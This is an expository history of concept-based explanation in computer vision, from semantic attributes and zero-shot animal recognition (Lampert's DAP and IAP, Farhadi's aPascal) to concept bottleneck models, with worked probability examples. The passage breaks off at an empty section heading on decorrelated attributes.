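# A history of concept-based explanation, from semantic attributes to concept bottleneck models

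## What attributes, concepts and concept bottlenecks are

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine-learning research that describes a model's behaviour in terms people already use. An image classifier computes with pixels and thousands of internal numbers, but a person who wants to understand its output would rather have it explained in terms of stripes, hooves or, in an x-ray, a bone spur. The work began in computer vision. Vittorio Ferrari and Andrew Zisserman trained detectors for simple colours and textures in 2007, and several groups moved on to larger vocabularies in 2009. Some later systems compute the human terms first and derive their answer from them, while others look for the terms inside an ordinary trained model without changing it.

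The early papers use the word *attribute* for a nameable property that many classes share. Feris, Lampert and Parikh (2017), in *Visual Attributes*, give furry, yellow and four-legged as examples, and require that people can understand an attribute and that a machine can detect it. "Endangered" does not qualify, because a photograph of an animal does not show it, nor does a statistic of pixel gradients, which is easy to detect but has no name. Since about 2017, interpretability researchers have preferred the broader term *concept*, which means any human-understandable property used to explain or constrain a model. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use it for a high-level characteristic of the data whose meaning a human defines. A concept can be a clinical finding that matters for only one disease, or the tone of a paragraph.

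### Four designs for one photograph

Take a photograph of a zebra and a program that has to name the animal.

The most common design is an end-to-end model, which goes straight from image to label. Engineers collect photographs with their class names and adjust the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the names. Between the pixels and the word "zebra", the network computes layers of numbers, called activations, and training does not assign a particular meaning to any of them. If the network labels a zebra "horse", the user can see the mistake but has no way to find out whether the stripes affected the output. To add the okapi to the classes, the engineers need photographs of okapis.

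A second way to build the program puts attributes between image and label. One classifier estimates whether the animal is striped, another whether it has hooves, another whether it has paws. A table then connects these properties to animals:

| Class | striped | has hooves | has paws |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is an attribute signature. In *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, Akata, Perronnin and colleagues also use the zebra as an example, with a one for "has stripes" and a zero for "has paws". Suppose the three classifiers give the photograph probabilities of 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.1 for paws. A simple rule multiplies, for each animal, the probabilities that the attributes have the values in its row. The zebra gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, the horse 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 and the tiger 0.9 × 0.2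 × 0.1 = 0.018, so the program answers "zebra". The multiplication treats the attributes as independent, which is plainly false of hooves and paws, and Akata and colleagues list this assumption as one of the approach's weaknesses.

The program can give this answer even if its training set contained no zebras, because it can learn "striped" from tigers and "has hooves" from horses. The only information it needs about zebras is their row in the table. Assigning inputs to classes that had no labelled training examples is called zero-shot classification.

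Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the general form as $f(g(x))$. The function $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of $k$ concept values, and $f$ turns that list into the label. The list is the bottleneck, because the image can affect the label only through it. A model that predicts attributes alongside the label, as a second output, has no bottleneck, so changing its value for "striped" does not change the label. A model also has no bottleneck if its final step receives the attributes together with other features of the image. Changing "striped" then does change the output, but the image still affects the label through those other features, and nobody can alter one concept in isolation.

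People can write $f$ by hand, as in the table above, or fit it to training data. Adding a class to a handwritten table takes one new row. Fitting $f$ requires labelled examples of every class, but it sets the weight of each attribute from the data. The attribute papers of 2009 are known mostly for the table, while Koh and colleagues fit $f$.

Both versions need attribute labels, which can be class-level or instance-level. Class-level labels apply to a whole class. All zebras are striped and hooved, so every zebra photograph gets those labels. Instance-level labels describe a single image. If a zebra stands in tall grass, the class-level label for "has hooves" is still one, but an annotator who looks at the photograph may well enter a zero. Class-level labels take far less work, since fifty classes need only fifty rows of labels, however many photographs there are. However, they also mean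 that the hoof classifier is trained on some images labeled as having hooves where only grass is visible. For medical images, class-level labels would make little sense, because two knees with the same grade of arthritis can differ in their bone spurs.

A post-hoc explanation starts with a model already trained without regard to explaining it. The engineers leave the end-to-end zebra classifier unchanged. They run photographs with and without stripes through the network and record the activations $h(x)$ at some layer. Then they fit a linear classifier, $w \cdot h(x) + b$, called a linear probe, to separate the two groups. If the probe works well on new photographs, the activations contain information about stripes that a weighted sum can extract, and the weights $w$ give a direction in activation space, called a concept vector for "striped".

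The probe does not show that the network uses that information when it outputs "zebra". TCAV, a later method, therefore measures how the class score changes as the activations move along the concept vector. Koh and colleagues also note that the network may not have learned the concept, and that even if it has, post-hoc methods offer no straightforward way to edit the concept and recompute the label.

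Researchers usually contrast post-hoc explanation with inherently interpretable models, which need no separate explanation because a person can read their computation. The toy bottleneck is only partly interpretable in this sense. Anyone can check its three multiplications, but if a neural network estimates "striped" from the pixels, that part of the computation is as opaque as the end-to-end model.

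The remaining design compares image and text in one space. It rests on embeddings: vectors that represent images, words or classes, placed so that similar things lie close together. One function maps the photograph to a vector and another maps each class to a vector, and the program picks the class that fits the photograph best. Akata and colleagues measure the fit by

$$F(x, y; W) = \theta(x)^{\top} W \varphi(y),$$

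where $\theta(x)$ is the embedding of the image, $\varphi(y)$ the embedding of the class, and $W$ a matrix that training adjusts until correct classes score higher than wrong ones. In the version they first presented in 2013, in *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification*, $\varphi(y)$ is simply the attribute signature, so the zebra's vector is its row of the table. The attributes are still there, but their role is looser than in a bottleneck. Training rewards the right ranking of classes, and nothing in it forces the coordinate with the name "striped" to measure stripes.

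Any other vector that describes a class can replace the signature, such as one computed from how a word is used in large collections of text. Vision-language models are trained on pairs of images and text to represent whole phrases and images in the same vector space. A user can then compare a picture with "a zebra" or with "an animal with stripes", but the classifier does not use the stripes comparison to identify a zebra unless someone builds it that way. "Zero-shot" also has a looser meaning for these models, because their training pairs may include many captioned images of zebras even though the user has supplied no labelled ones.

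### Two reasons for wanting attributes

The older motive is the shortage of examples. Photographs of dogs and cars are plentiful, but most of the world's categories are rare. Feris and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which much of computer vision relied, has 30 mushroom categories with 1,000 images each, while nature has more than ten thousand species. Police looking for a suspect may have an eyewitness description but no picture. Someone who has never seen an elephant can pick one out after reading that elephants are large and grey with long trunks. A table of attributes gives a classifier a crude version of the same ability.

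The other motive is to make a decision understandable and open to correction. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who grades the severity of arthritis with the help of a model. She wants to know whether the narrow space between the joints drove the grade. If she notices that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur, she wants to correct the mistake and get a new grade. In the toy bottleneck, this takes one edit. Suppose the photograph shows a horse behind a fence, and the shadows of the bars have raised "striped" to 0.9. When the user sets that value to 0, the zebra's score falls to 0, the horse's rises to 0.72, and the answer changes to horse. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the output is called an intervention.

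An intervention changes the model, not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its prediction of the arthritis grade, because the model uses swelling as evidence.

Recognising unseen animals only requires attribute scores that separate the classes. A "striped" detector that actually responds to dry savannah grass may do this tolerably well, as long as the zebras stand in grass and the horses do not. But its score is worthless as an explanation, or as a value for a user to correct. Bjøru and colleagues say that an explanation has to be understandable to the person who receives it and faithful to the model it describes. They add that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it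 matches what they already expected. People expect to be told that a zebra has stripes, so the familiarity of that explanation is no evidence that it describes the model correctly.

### Where the vocabulary came from

Computer vision took its attributes from psychology, and some of the researchers acknowledged this. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues trace their notion of attributes to the literature on concepts and categories. They cite the psychologist Gregory Murphy's *The big book of concepts* (2002) for a review of that literature, and *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, by Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), for the idea of a basic level. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) adopted a table of animals and properties from the psychologist Daniel Osherson and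 his colleagues.

Rosch and colleagues argued that categories are not arbitrary divisions of a continuum, because certain properties tend to occur together. A creature with feathers, for example, is more likely to have wings than a creature with fur. They gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels of generality, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and asked them to list every attribute they could think of. They counted an attribute only if at least six of the twenty students given the same word had listed it. Furniture had three such attributes, while chair, table and lamp averaged nine, and more specific names such as kitchen chair added few more. The middle level is the basic level, the most general one at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common. Categories at this level also have the highest total *cue validity*, which adds up how well each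 attribute predicts the category. Stripes are a good cue for a zebra, but a weaker one the more tigers there are, because tigers have stripes too.

The word "concept" changed its meaning when machine learning adopted it. Psychologists use it for the mental representation of a category. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an introductory text, distinguishes the category of trucks in the world from the concept of trucks in someone's head. In that sense, *zebra* is the concept and *striped* is one of its features, whereas in interpretability research *striped* is the concept and *zebra* is the class.

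In Rosch's 1976 experiments, an attribute was whatever the participants agreed on. Rosch later came to doubt that attributes can simply be observed in objects. *Principles of Categorization* (1978) notes that some of the participants' answers made sense only to someone who already knew the category. A person has to know that an object is a chair to identify part of it as a "seat", and a piano is "large" for furniture but small compared with a building. Attribute tables for machines have the same problem. The people who fill them in already know what a zebra is, so they may list some attributes that a detector without that knowledge could not find in the pixels.

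### The cases by date

| Year | Case | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Unseen animals | Lampert and colleagues recognise animal classes without training photographs, from a table of attributes |
| 2009 | Objects by description | Farhadi and colleagues make describing an object the goal, ahead of naming it |
| 2009 | Face attributes | Detectors for nameable traits turn a face into a list of scores |
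| 2010 | Object Bank | The responses of many object detectors represent a scene |
| 2011 | Caltech-UCSD Birds | A dataset of 200 bird species with attribute labels, which later work on concepts reuses |
| 2013 | Label embedding and word vectors | Classes become vectors, from attributes or from text |
| 2017 | Network Dissection | A method for matching single units of a trained network to labelled concepts |
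| 2018 | TCAV | A test of how far a class score depends on a concept that the user defines |
| 2019 | The case for interpretable models | An argument against relying on post-hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions |
| 2020 | Concept bottleneck models | Koh and colleagues turn end-to-end networks into bottlenecks that allow interventions |
| 2021 | CLIP | A vision-language model that places images and text in one embedding space |
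| 2023 | Bottlenecks with written concepts | Language models propose the concepts, in place of human annotators |
| 2023–2026 | Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders | Researchers look for concepts as directions or dictionary features in language models |

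## Recognising unseen animals from a table of attributes

In 2009 Lampert and colleagues trained a program on photographs of forty kinds of animal and tested it on ten others, including leopards, rats and Persian cats. The program had no pictures of these ten to learn from, only a row of attribute values for each, from a table that goes back to a 1991 psychology paper.

An ordinary classifier cannot learn a class without pictures of it, so people have to supply some link between the old classes and the new ones. Lampert and colleagues wanted a link that takes very little effort to specify and needs only common knowledge. Attribute labels for whole classes meet both conditions, because a new animal needs only one row in the table, and most people can fill in the row for a leopard without expert help.

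### Zero-data and zero-shot learning

Other researchers had already worked on the general problem. *Generalizing to a zero-data task* (Larochelle, Bengio and Courville, 2006) defined a zero-data task as one for which no training data are available. (Facebook's *What is zero shot learning* dates the name to 2008, two years too late.) The approach in *Generalization to a zero-data task* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2007) is to give every task $z$ a description $d(z)$ in advance and to learn from related tasks that do have data. The intended applications were drug discovery and recommending songs or films. A new film, for example, can be described by its director and genre before it has any ratings. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) reported experiments on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery.

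The term "zero-shot learning", which became the standard name, appears in the title of *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009). A semantic output code is a list of meaningful properties that represents a class. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as mapping an input into the space of these properties and picking the class whose list is nearest. The abstract of the 2009 animal paper uses neither "zero-shot" nor the other name, "zero-data" learning, but the longer journal version, *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2013), uses both.

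### Osherson's table and the photographs

Lampert and colleagues built the dataset for the animal experiments around an existing table of attributes. According to the download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), Animals with Attributes has 30,475 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 numeric attribute values for each class. The smallest class has 92 images. The page credits the table to *Default probability* (1991), by Daniel Osherson and four colleagues, and to a 2006 paper by Charles Kemp and others.

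The numbers in Osherson's table record how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. People judged the animals in general, without having seen the photographs that Lampert and colleagues later paired with the table. The table has 4,250 entries, whereas labelling every image separately would have required about 2.6 million labels.

The vocabulary includes colours such as black and brown, body parts such as paws and a long neck, ways of moving, and habitats such as desert and coast. The lecture *Learning using attributes* uses the dataset to explain that a useful attribute should discriminate between classes without being specific to one. "Is made of atoms" fails because it is true of every animal. An attribute that only one animal has would also fail. If that animal is in the test set, the training images contain no positive examples, and if it is in the training set, none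 of the new animals has the attribute.

The forty training classes supply all the images for learning the attributes, and ten separate classes supply the images for testing. Lampert and colleagues could publish only numerical features computed from the photographs because, according to Xian and colleagues, the images had no public licence.

### Direct Attribute Prediction

Lampert and colleagues proposed two ways of using the table. In Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP), they trained one classifier per attribute. For "striped", they treated the training photographs of striped animals as positive examples and all the others as negative, and fitted a classifier that returns a probability. They repeated this for all 85 attributes. They used the class names of the training animals only to look up the attribute labels.

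The rest is probability theory. Let $x$ be a photograph, $z$ one of the unseen classes, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$ a list of yes-or-no attribute values, and $a^z$ the row of the table for class $z$. The attribute classifiers give $p(a_m \mid x)$ for each attribute separately. To get the probability of a whole list, DAP treats the attributes as independent once the image is given:

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_m \mid x).$$

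DAP also assumes that a class fixes its attributes completely. If the animal is a zebra, the list is the zebra's row with probability 1, and any other list has probability 0. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of a class for a known list:

$$p(z \mid a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(z)}{p(a^z)} & \text{if } a = a^z, \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nobody knows the true list for a new photograph, so DAP sums over all possible lists, weighting each by its probability. With 85 attributes there are $2^{85}$ lists, but every term except the one for $a^z$ is zero:

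$$p(z \mid x) = \sum_{a} p(z \mid a)\, p(a \mid x) = \frac{p(z)}{p(a^z)} \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_m^z \mid x).$$

DAP is a bottleneck with a handwritten final step, since $x$ does not appear in $p(z \mid a)$.

Two quantities in the formula still need values. Lampert and colleagues treat all test classes as equally likely beforehand, so $p(z)$ drops out of the comparison. They estimate how common each attribute is from the training classes and multiply these frequencies to get $p(a^z)$. The program then chooses the class with the largest value of

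$$\prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^z \mid x)}{p(a_m^z)}.$$

The denominator matters for rare attributes. Suppose five of the forty training animals are striped, so the frequency of stripes is 0.125, and the classifier gives a new photograph a 0.5 probability of showing stripes. The factor for a striped class is then 0.5 / 0.125 = 4, and the factor for an unstriped class is 0.5 / 0.875, or about 0.57. The 0.5 counts as evidence for stripes because it is four times their usual rate.

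If half of the training animals have each attribute, the denominators cancel and the rule reduces to the plain multiplication used in the earlier zebra example. This time the candidates are zebra, pig and dolphin, and the classifiers return 0.9 for striped, 0.8 for hooved and 0.1 for swims.

| Class | striped | hooved | swims | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 |
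| pig | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 |
| dolphin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 |

The three products add up to 0.722. The remaining 0.278 belongs to combinations of attributes that match no animal in the table, such as a striped swimmer with hooves. If the photograph must show one of the three animals, dividing each product by 0.722 gives the zebra a probability of about 90 per cent and the pig about 10 per cent.

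The nearest-list rule of semantic output codes also gives zebra. The squared distance from the predicted values (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) is 0.06 to the zebra's row, 0.86 to the pig's and 2.26 to the dolphin's.

If the table gains a fourth column, "has stripes", which means the same as "striped" and whose classifier also returns 0.9, the zebra's product becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.583 and the pig's becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0072. The preference for the zebra rises from 9:1 to 81:1, although the new column adds no information. A third column with the same meaning would raise it to 729:1.

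In this example the repetition only makes the program overconfident, but in a closer case it changes the answer. Suppose the classifiers return 0.6 for striped and 0.65 for pink on a photograph of a pig with faint shadows across its back, and the other attributes do not separate pig from zebra. Stripes favour the zebra by 1.5 to 1 and pinkness favours the pig by about 1.86 to 1, so the program labels the photograph "pig". If the table lists stripes twice, the factor for the zebra rises to 2.25 and the label changes to "zebra". Osherson's table has no exact duplicates that matter, but "fast", "active" and "agility" come close, as do "walks" and "quadrupedal".

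### Indirect Attribute Prediction

Indirect Attribute Prediction (IAP) uses the same table but has no attribute classifiers. The engineers train an ordinary multi-class classifier on the forty known animals. Given a photograph of an unknown animal, it returns a probability for each known one, $p(y_k \mid x)$. The table then converts these into attribute probabilities:

$$p(a_m \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a_m \mid y_k)\, p(y_k \mid x),$$

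where $K$ is the number of training classes and $p(a_m \mid y_k)$ is simply the table's value for animal $y_k$. From there IAP continues as DAP does. Its practical attraction is that anyone who already has a classifier for the known animals can add the table without training anything else.

However, IAP can only produce attribute values that are averages of known animals' rows. Suppose a classifier trained on horses, tigers and seals gives a zebra photograph probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In this table, only the tiger is striped, only the horse is hooved and only the seal swims, so the attribute probabilities are 0.3 for striped, 0.6 for hooved and 0.1 for swims. Again omitting the denominators, the zebra's product is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162 and the pig's is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378, so the program predicts "pig". The stripe probability is low because the classifier rated the horse most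 likely, and horses have no stripes. A separate stripe classifier could have detected the stripes regardless of the animal's body shape.

### How well the two methods worked

Lampert and colleagues report an accuracy of 40.5 per cent for DAP and 27.8 per cent for IAP on the ten unseen classes, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Ordinary multi-class classification, which needs labelled images of the classes it recognises, reached 65.9 per cent. DAP therefore achieved a little over half of ordinary classification's improvement over guessing, and IAP about a third, without any training images of these animals. Each accuracy is an average over classes, so an animal with few photographs counts as much as one with many.

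The result showed that the transfer works, but DAP was not a usable animal recogniser. It was still wrong on about six photographs in ten, and it chose only among the ten new animals, while a program used in the field would have to choose among the forty familiar ones as well.

In a presentation at the University of Texas on the paper by Lampert and colleagues, Abhishek Sinha noted that IAP never predicted five of the ten test classes in the original results. His own run of the method reached 27.4 per cent, close to the published figure. It recognised animals well when the first step had mapped them to similar training animals. The other animals either had no close relative in the training set or had one that the classifier missed.

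Sinha then added nine of the training classes, including polar bear, lion and dolphin, to the test. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 26.5 per cent, although these animals should have been easy because the program had been trained on pictures of them. The comparison is a little unfair, since there were now nineteen possible answers instead of ten. According to Sinha, the first step did map the familiar animals to the right class, but the attribute bottleneck then lost that information, and the program chose another animal with a similar row of attributes.

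He also grouped correlated attributes into "super attributes", a crude remedy for double counting. Grouping reduced the confusion of rats with leopards, which probably came from high scores for paws and claws. But IAP, which had told Persian cats from leopards before the grouping, labelled both "leopard" afterwards.

Better image features later raised the scores. With features from a deep network, ISTA (2017) lists 57.1 per cent for DAP and 48.1 for IAP on the original split. The scores drop to 44.1 and 35.9 on a revised split, which was introduced because the images used to train the network had included some of the supposedly unseen animals.

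### Attributes that no photograph shows

Some of the 85 attributes, such as "furry" and "brown", are visible, but others, such as "smart", "strong", "weak", "new world" and "old world", have no visible form. Lampert and colleagues allowed descriptions to use any semantic attributes, "like shape, color or even geographic information".

A classifier for "smart" is trained with all the photographs of animals that people consider smart as its positive examples. Intelligence is not visible in the pixels, so the classifier fits whatever visual pattern happens to separate these animals from the rest, perhaps a type of fur or a leafy background. Similarly, a classifier for "arctic" may well learn to detect snow.

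Like the "striped" detector that responds to savannah grass, such a classifier may help tell new animals apart, but its score is no use as an explanation. Lampert and colleagues wanted attributes for transfer from one set of animals to another, not for explanation, and they judged the attribute layer by the accuracy of the final class predictions.

The attributes needed human names because a person had to be able to write the row for a new class. Jayaraman and Grauman point out in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* that intermediate features discovered by a method itself may be easier to detect and better at separating classes, but a person cannot use them to define a new animal without knowing what they mean. Nobody in this early work tested whether the attributes were also readable for someone who wanted to understand the answer.

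### Why attribute predictions are unreliable

Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) considered zero-shot recognition with attributes still a "proof of concept". They thought its weakness was in predicting the attributes, which are often harder to learn than the object classes. A classifier whose only furry examples are brown bears cannot separate "furry" from "brown". The same word can also cover very different appearances, as with a bumpy road and a bumpy rash. Chen and Grauman (2014) give the example of a fluffy dog and a fluffy towel, and argue that a single attribute classifier for all classes fails in such cases.

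Xian and colleagues also object to the two-stage design itself. DAP trains its classifiers to predict attributes, but the user wants the class. Training can therefore improve accuracy on an attribute that doesn't help distinguish the ten test animals, while leaving errors on the one that would separate a leopard from a Persian cat.

Palatucci and colleagues had already derived bounds on how much error the attribute classifiers may make, but Jayaraman and Grauman point out that these bounds do not reduce the damage the errors do. DAP uses each classifier's confidence for each photograph but has no information about how often that classifier is wrong. If the classifiers for two attributes both return 0.9, DAP counts them equally, even if one of them returns 0.9 for half of the images where its attribute is absent.

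Their remedy is to replace the multiplication with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the attributes, such as whether the score for "grey" exceeds a threshold. Since there are no photographs of the unseen classes, they train the trees on the rows of the table. With perfect attribute classifiers, the elephant's row would go entirely down the "grey" branch. But if the grey classifier detects only 60 per cent of grey things in held-out images, the method sends 0.6 of the elephant's row down that branch and 0.4 down the other.

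This changes which questions the trees use. At each branching, the training algorithm picks the question with the highest information gain, the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the class. For two equally likely animals, one grey and one not, a perfect grey classifier gives a gain of 1 bit. A classifier that fires on 60 per cent of grey things and 10 per cent of others gives about 0.21 bits. One that fires on 60 per cent of both gives zero, so the trees never use it. Under this scheme, an attribute such as "smart" can stay in the table without doing harm even if its classifier is worthless.

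The method also accounts for class-level labels that do not fit the image, as with the zebra whose hooves are hidden in grass. Jayaraman and Grauman found that such labels often marked an attribute as present when it was missing from the image, but rarely marked a visible attribute as absent. They therefore trained on extra copies of each row with some of the ones switched to zeros.

On Animals with Attributes, the forest raised accuracy from DAP's 40.5 per cent to 43.0. The gain was larger when training images were scarce. With 500 images for learning the attributes, DAP reached 20.4 per cent and the forest 28.0. In a simulation with perfect attribute scores, every method tested classified every image correctly, so the rows of the table were distinctive enough and the errors came from the attribute detectors. When the forest was given the detectors' true error rates on the ten unseen animals,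 which a real user could not know, its accuracy rose to 54.2 per cent. A detector's error rate on familiar animals is evidently a poor guide to its error rate on unseen ones.

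## Describing objects instead of naming them

Lampert and colleagues used attributes to predict an object's class. At the same 2009 conference, Farhadi and colleagues proposed making the attributes themselves the goal. They wanted a system that could describe an unfamiliar animal as hairy and four-legged, or report that a particular dog had spots. Such descriptions are correct only if each classifier has learned the right property.

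### Colours and patterns from an image search

Two years earlier, Ferrari and Zisserman's *Learning Visual Attributes* had trained a program to recognise four colours (red, green, blue and yellow) and three patterns (stripes, dots and checkerboards). The program divides an image into segments of uniform colour or texture. It treats a colour as a property of one segment and a pattern as a property of pairs of segments. Stripes, for example, are long, fairly straight segments that lie side by side, nearly parallel and with similar areas. The two colours of a stripe pattern must stay the same within an image but can differ between images, so one model covers both zebras and striped shirts.

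Most of the training images came from typing the attribute's name into Google's image search. For each colour, Ferrari and Zisserman took the 14 images on the first page of results, of which 21 to 36 per cent had nothing to do with the colour. Even the relevant images were a problem, because most of the area in the "red" images was white. A program that looked only for what these images had in common would have learned white. The training procedure therefore looks for the model $M$ that maximises

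$$\frac{p(I_+ \mid M)}{p(I_- \mid M)},$$

where $I_+$ are the images from the search for "red" and $I_-$ the images from the searches for the other colours. White is common in both sets, so it raises the denominator along with the numerator, whereas red raises mainly the numerator. On new photographs, the red and yellow models were right more than 90 per cent of the time, at the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally frequent.

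This remedy depends on the negative images. If all the red images had shown cars and none of the others had, the ratio could not have distinguished the color red from the appearance of a car. Such coincidences are hard to avoid with a larger vocabulary.

### Sixty-four attributes, labelled object by object

Farhadi and colleagues listed 64 attributes covering shapes ("is 3D boxy"), parts ("has wheel") and materials ("has wood"). They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label about 12,000 objects from PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard recognition dataset. Its 20 classes include people, animals, vehicles and household objects, and the labelled version became known as aPascal.

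They collected a second set, aYahoo, from Yahoo's image search. It covers twelve other classes and has 2,644 images, according to *Learning Robust Visual-semantic Mapping for Zero-shot Learning* (2021). They chose classes that resemble those in aPascal but combine the attributes differently. The wolf resembles the dog, and the centaur has parts of both people and horses. A system trained on aPascal and tested on aYahoo therefore can't rely on the combinations it saw in training.

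The labels are instance-level, so an aeroplane whose wing is outside the picture does not count as having a wing. The researchers agreed with one another on 84.3 per cent of labels, the workers agreed with one another on 84.1 per cent, and the researchers agreed with the workers on 81.4 per cent. The workers were thus about as consistent as the researchers, but a detector's measured errors will include some cases that people would dispute.

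The system receives a box around each object, so it has to describe the object but not find it. It summarises the colours, textures, edges and small local shapes inside the box as 9,751 numbers, called base features. A separate classifier for each attribute uses these numbers to predict whether the object has that attribute.

### Attributes without names

The 64 attributes were too few to identify the objects, since a cat and a dog, for example, can have the same value for every attribute. Even when Farhadi and colleagues gave a simple classifier, Naive Bayes, the true attribute labels instead of predicted ones, it assigned only 74 per cent of the aPascal objects to the right class.

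Perfect attribute scores were enough to identify a class in the animal table, where every leopard has the same 85 values, but the labels in aPascal vary with what each picture shows. Naive Bayes also treats the attributes as independent within a class, so a better classifier might have exceeded 74 per cent, though no classifier can separate a cat from a dog if their attribute lists are identical.

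Farhadi and colleagues therefore added discriminative attributes, which have no names. To make each one, they randomly picked one to five classes or attributes for each side of a comparison, such as cats and dogs against sheep and horses, and ignored all other objects. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two sides using one type of base feature, such as texture. They generated tens of thousands of these splits and kept 1,000 that could be predicted well on held-out images.

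Ordinary naming on aPascal shows what each kind of attribute contributed. A linear classifier using the base features directly reached 58.5 per cent. With predictions of the 64 named attributes as its input, it reached only 54.6 per cent, and with the unnamed attributes added, 59.4 per cent. So the small gain over the base features depended on attributes that no person could use in a description. (In later bottleneck models the extra information can hide inside the named values themselves, a problem called leakage.)

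### When a wheel detector learns metal

In a training set of cars, motorbikes, buses and trains, every wheel has metal around it. Farhadi and colleagues point out that a "wheel" classifier trained on these images may learn to detect metal instead, and so miss the wheels on a wooden carriage. This is more likely when the labels apply to a whole bounding box, because they don't show where the wheel is.

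Suppose the training set has 100 cars, all metallic, and 100 dogs. The wheels are visible on 80 of the cars and hidden on the other 20. One feature detects metal. Another detects dark circles near the bottom of the box, and responds to 85 per cent of images with visible wheels and 10 per cent of images without them.

| Test | Metal feature | Circle feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 200 images | 90% | 88% |
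| Correct on the cars alone | 80% | 86% |
| Wheels found on wooden carriages | 0% | 85% |

On the full training set, metal is the better predictor of wheels. Conventional feature selection would keep it, because it works on every class that has wheels in the training data. Among the cars, however, it has the same value every time, so it can do no better than answering "wheel" for all of them. (The last row assumes that the circle feature works as well on carriages as on cars.)

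Farhadi and colleagues select features within each class for this reason. For "wheel", the procedure is as follows:

1. Take only the cars, and divide them into those with a visible wheel ($y_i = 1$) and those without ($y_i = -1$).
2. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which means finding weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_d |w_d|.$$

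The first term measures the errors. The second adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, so most of the 9,751 features end up with a weight of exactly zero. The remaining features are kept.

3. Repeat this separately for motorbikes, buses and trains.
4. Pool the features from all these classes, and use only them to train a single wheel classifier on the objects of every class.

The last step puts cars and dogs together again, but by then the metal features should be gone.

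To test this, Farhadi and colleagues compared how strongly "wheel" and "metallic" correlate in the labels and in the predictions. The true correlation is 0.71 in aPascal but only 0.17 in aYahoo. Classifiers trained on aPascal with all the features produced a correlation of 0.56 in their aYahoo predictions, so they had carried over much of the association from aPascal. With selected features, the correlation fell to 0.28, much closer to the true value.

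A lower correlation does not by itself show that the wheel detector improved, since a detector that answered at random would also have a correlation near zero. Farhadi and colleagues also checked where in the image the influential features were. After feature selection, they lay roughly on the right part of the object, but only for some attributes. A "hair" classifier trained without selection might respond to skin.

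### What the descriptions were good for

The better evidence comes from tasks that fail if an attribute classifier has learned the wrong property. Farhadi and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Task | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a new class from a written description | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Reporting that a typical attribute is missing | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Reporting an unexpected attribute | 24.5% | 47.3% |

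For the first task, a person describes each new class with a list of attributes. A goat, for instance, is four-legged and has a face, horns and fur. The system predicts the attributes of an image and picks the class with the nearest list. From descriptions alone, it reached 32.5 per cent accuracy on the twelve aYahoo classes, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the base features needed eight example images per class to match that accuracy.

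For the other two tasks, the system compares an object's predicted attributes with those typical of its class. It made 752 reports of missing attributes, such as an aeroplane with no visible wing, and about two thirds were correct. Of its 951 reports of unexpected attributes, slightly more than half were wrong. Unexpected attributes are rare by definition, so even a fairly good detector will probably produce many false alarms among the ordinary cases. Some errors are easy to understand, such as the "horn" it found on a road bike with curved handlebars. Other reports described something that was in the box but not part of the object, such as a "leaf" reported for a bird in a tree.

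Attributes also helped when examples were scarce. A classifier using predicted attributes needed about 40 training images per new class to match the accuracy that the base features reached with nearly 200. A follow-up paper, *Attribute-Centric Recognition for Cross-category Generalization* (Farhadi, Endres and Hoiem, 2010), removed the need for a box already drawn around the object. Its system uses detectors for parts and broad categories to find unfamiliar animals and vehicles, then infers properties such as pose.

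Although the dataset was built for describing objects, it became a standard test for naming them. Xian and colleagues include it among their zero-shot benchmarks, with the Pascal classes for training and the Yahoo classes for testing. However, it is a poor test for modern networks, many of which were pretrained on ImageNet. *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) notes that 21 of the dataset's 32 classes also occur in ImageNet.

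### Decorrelated attributes

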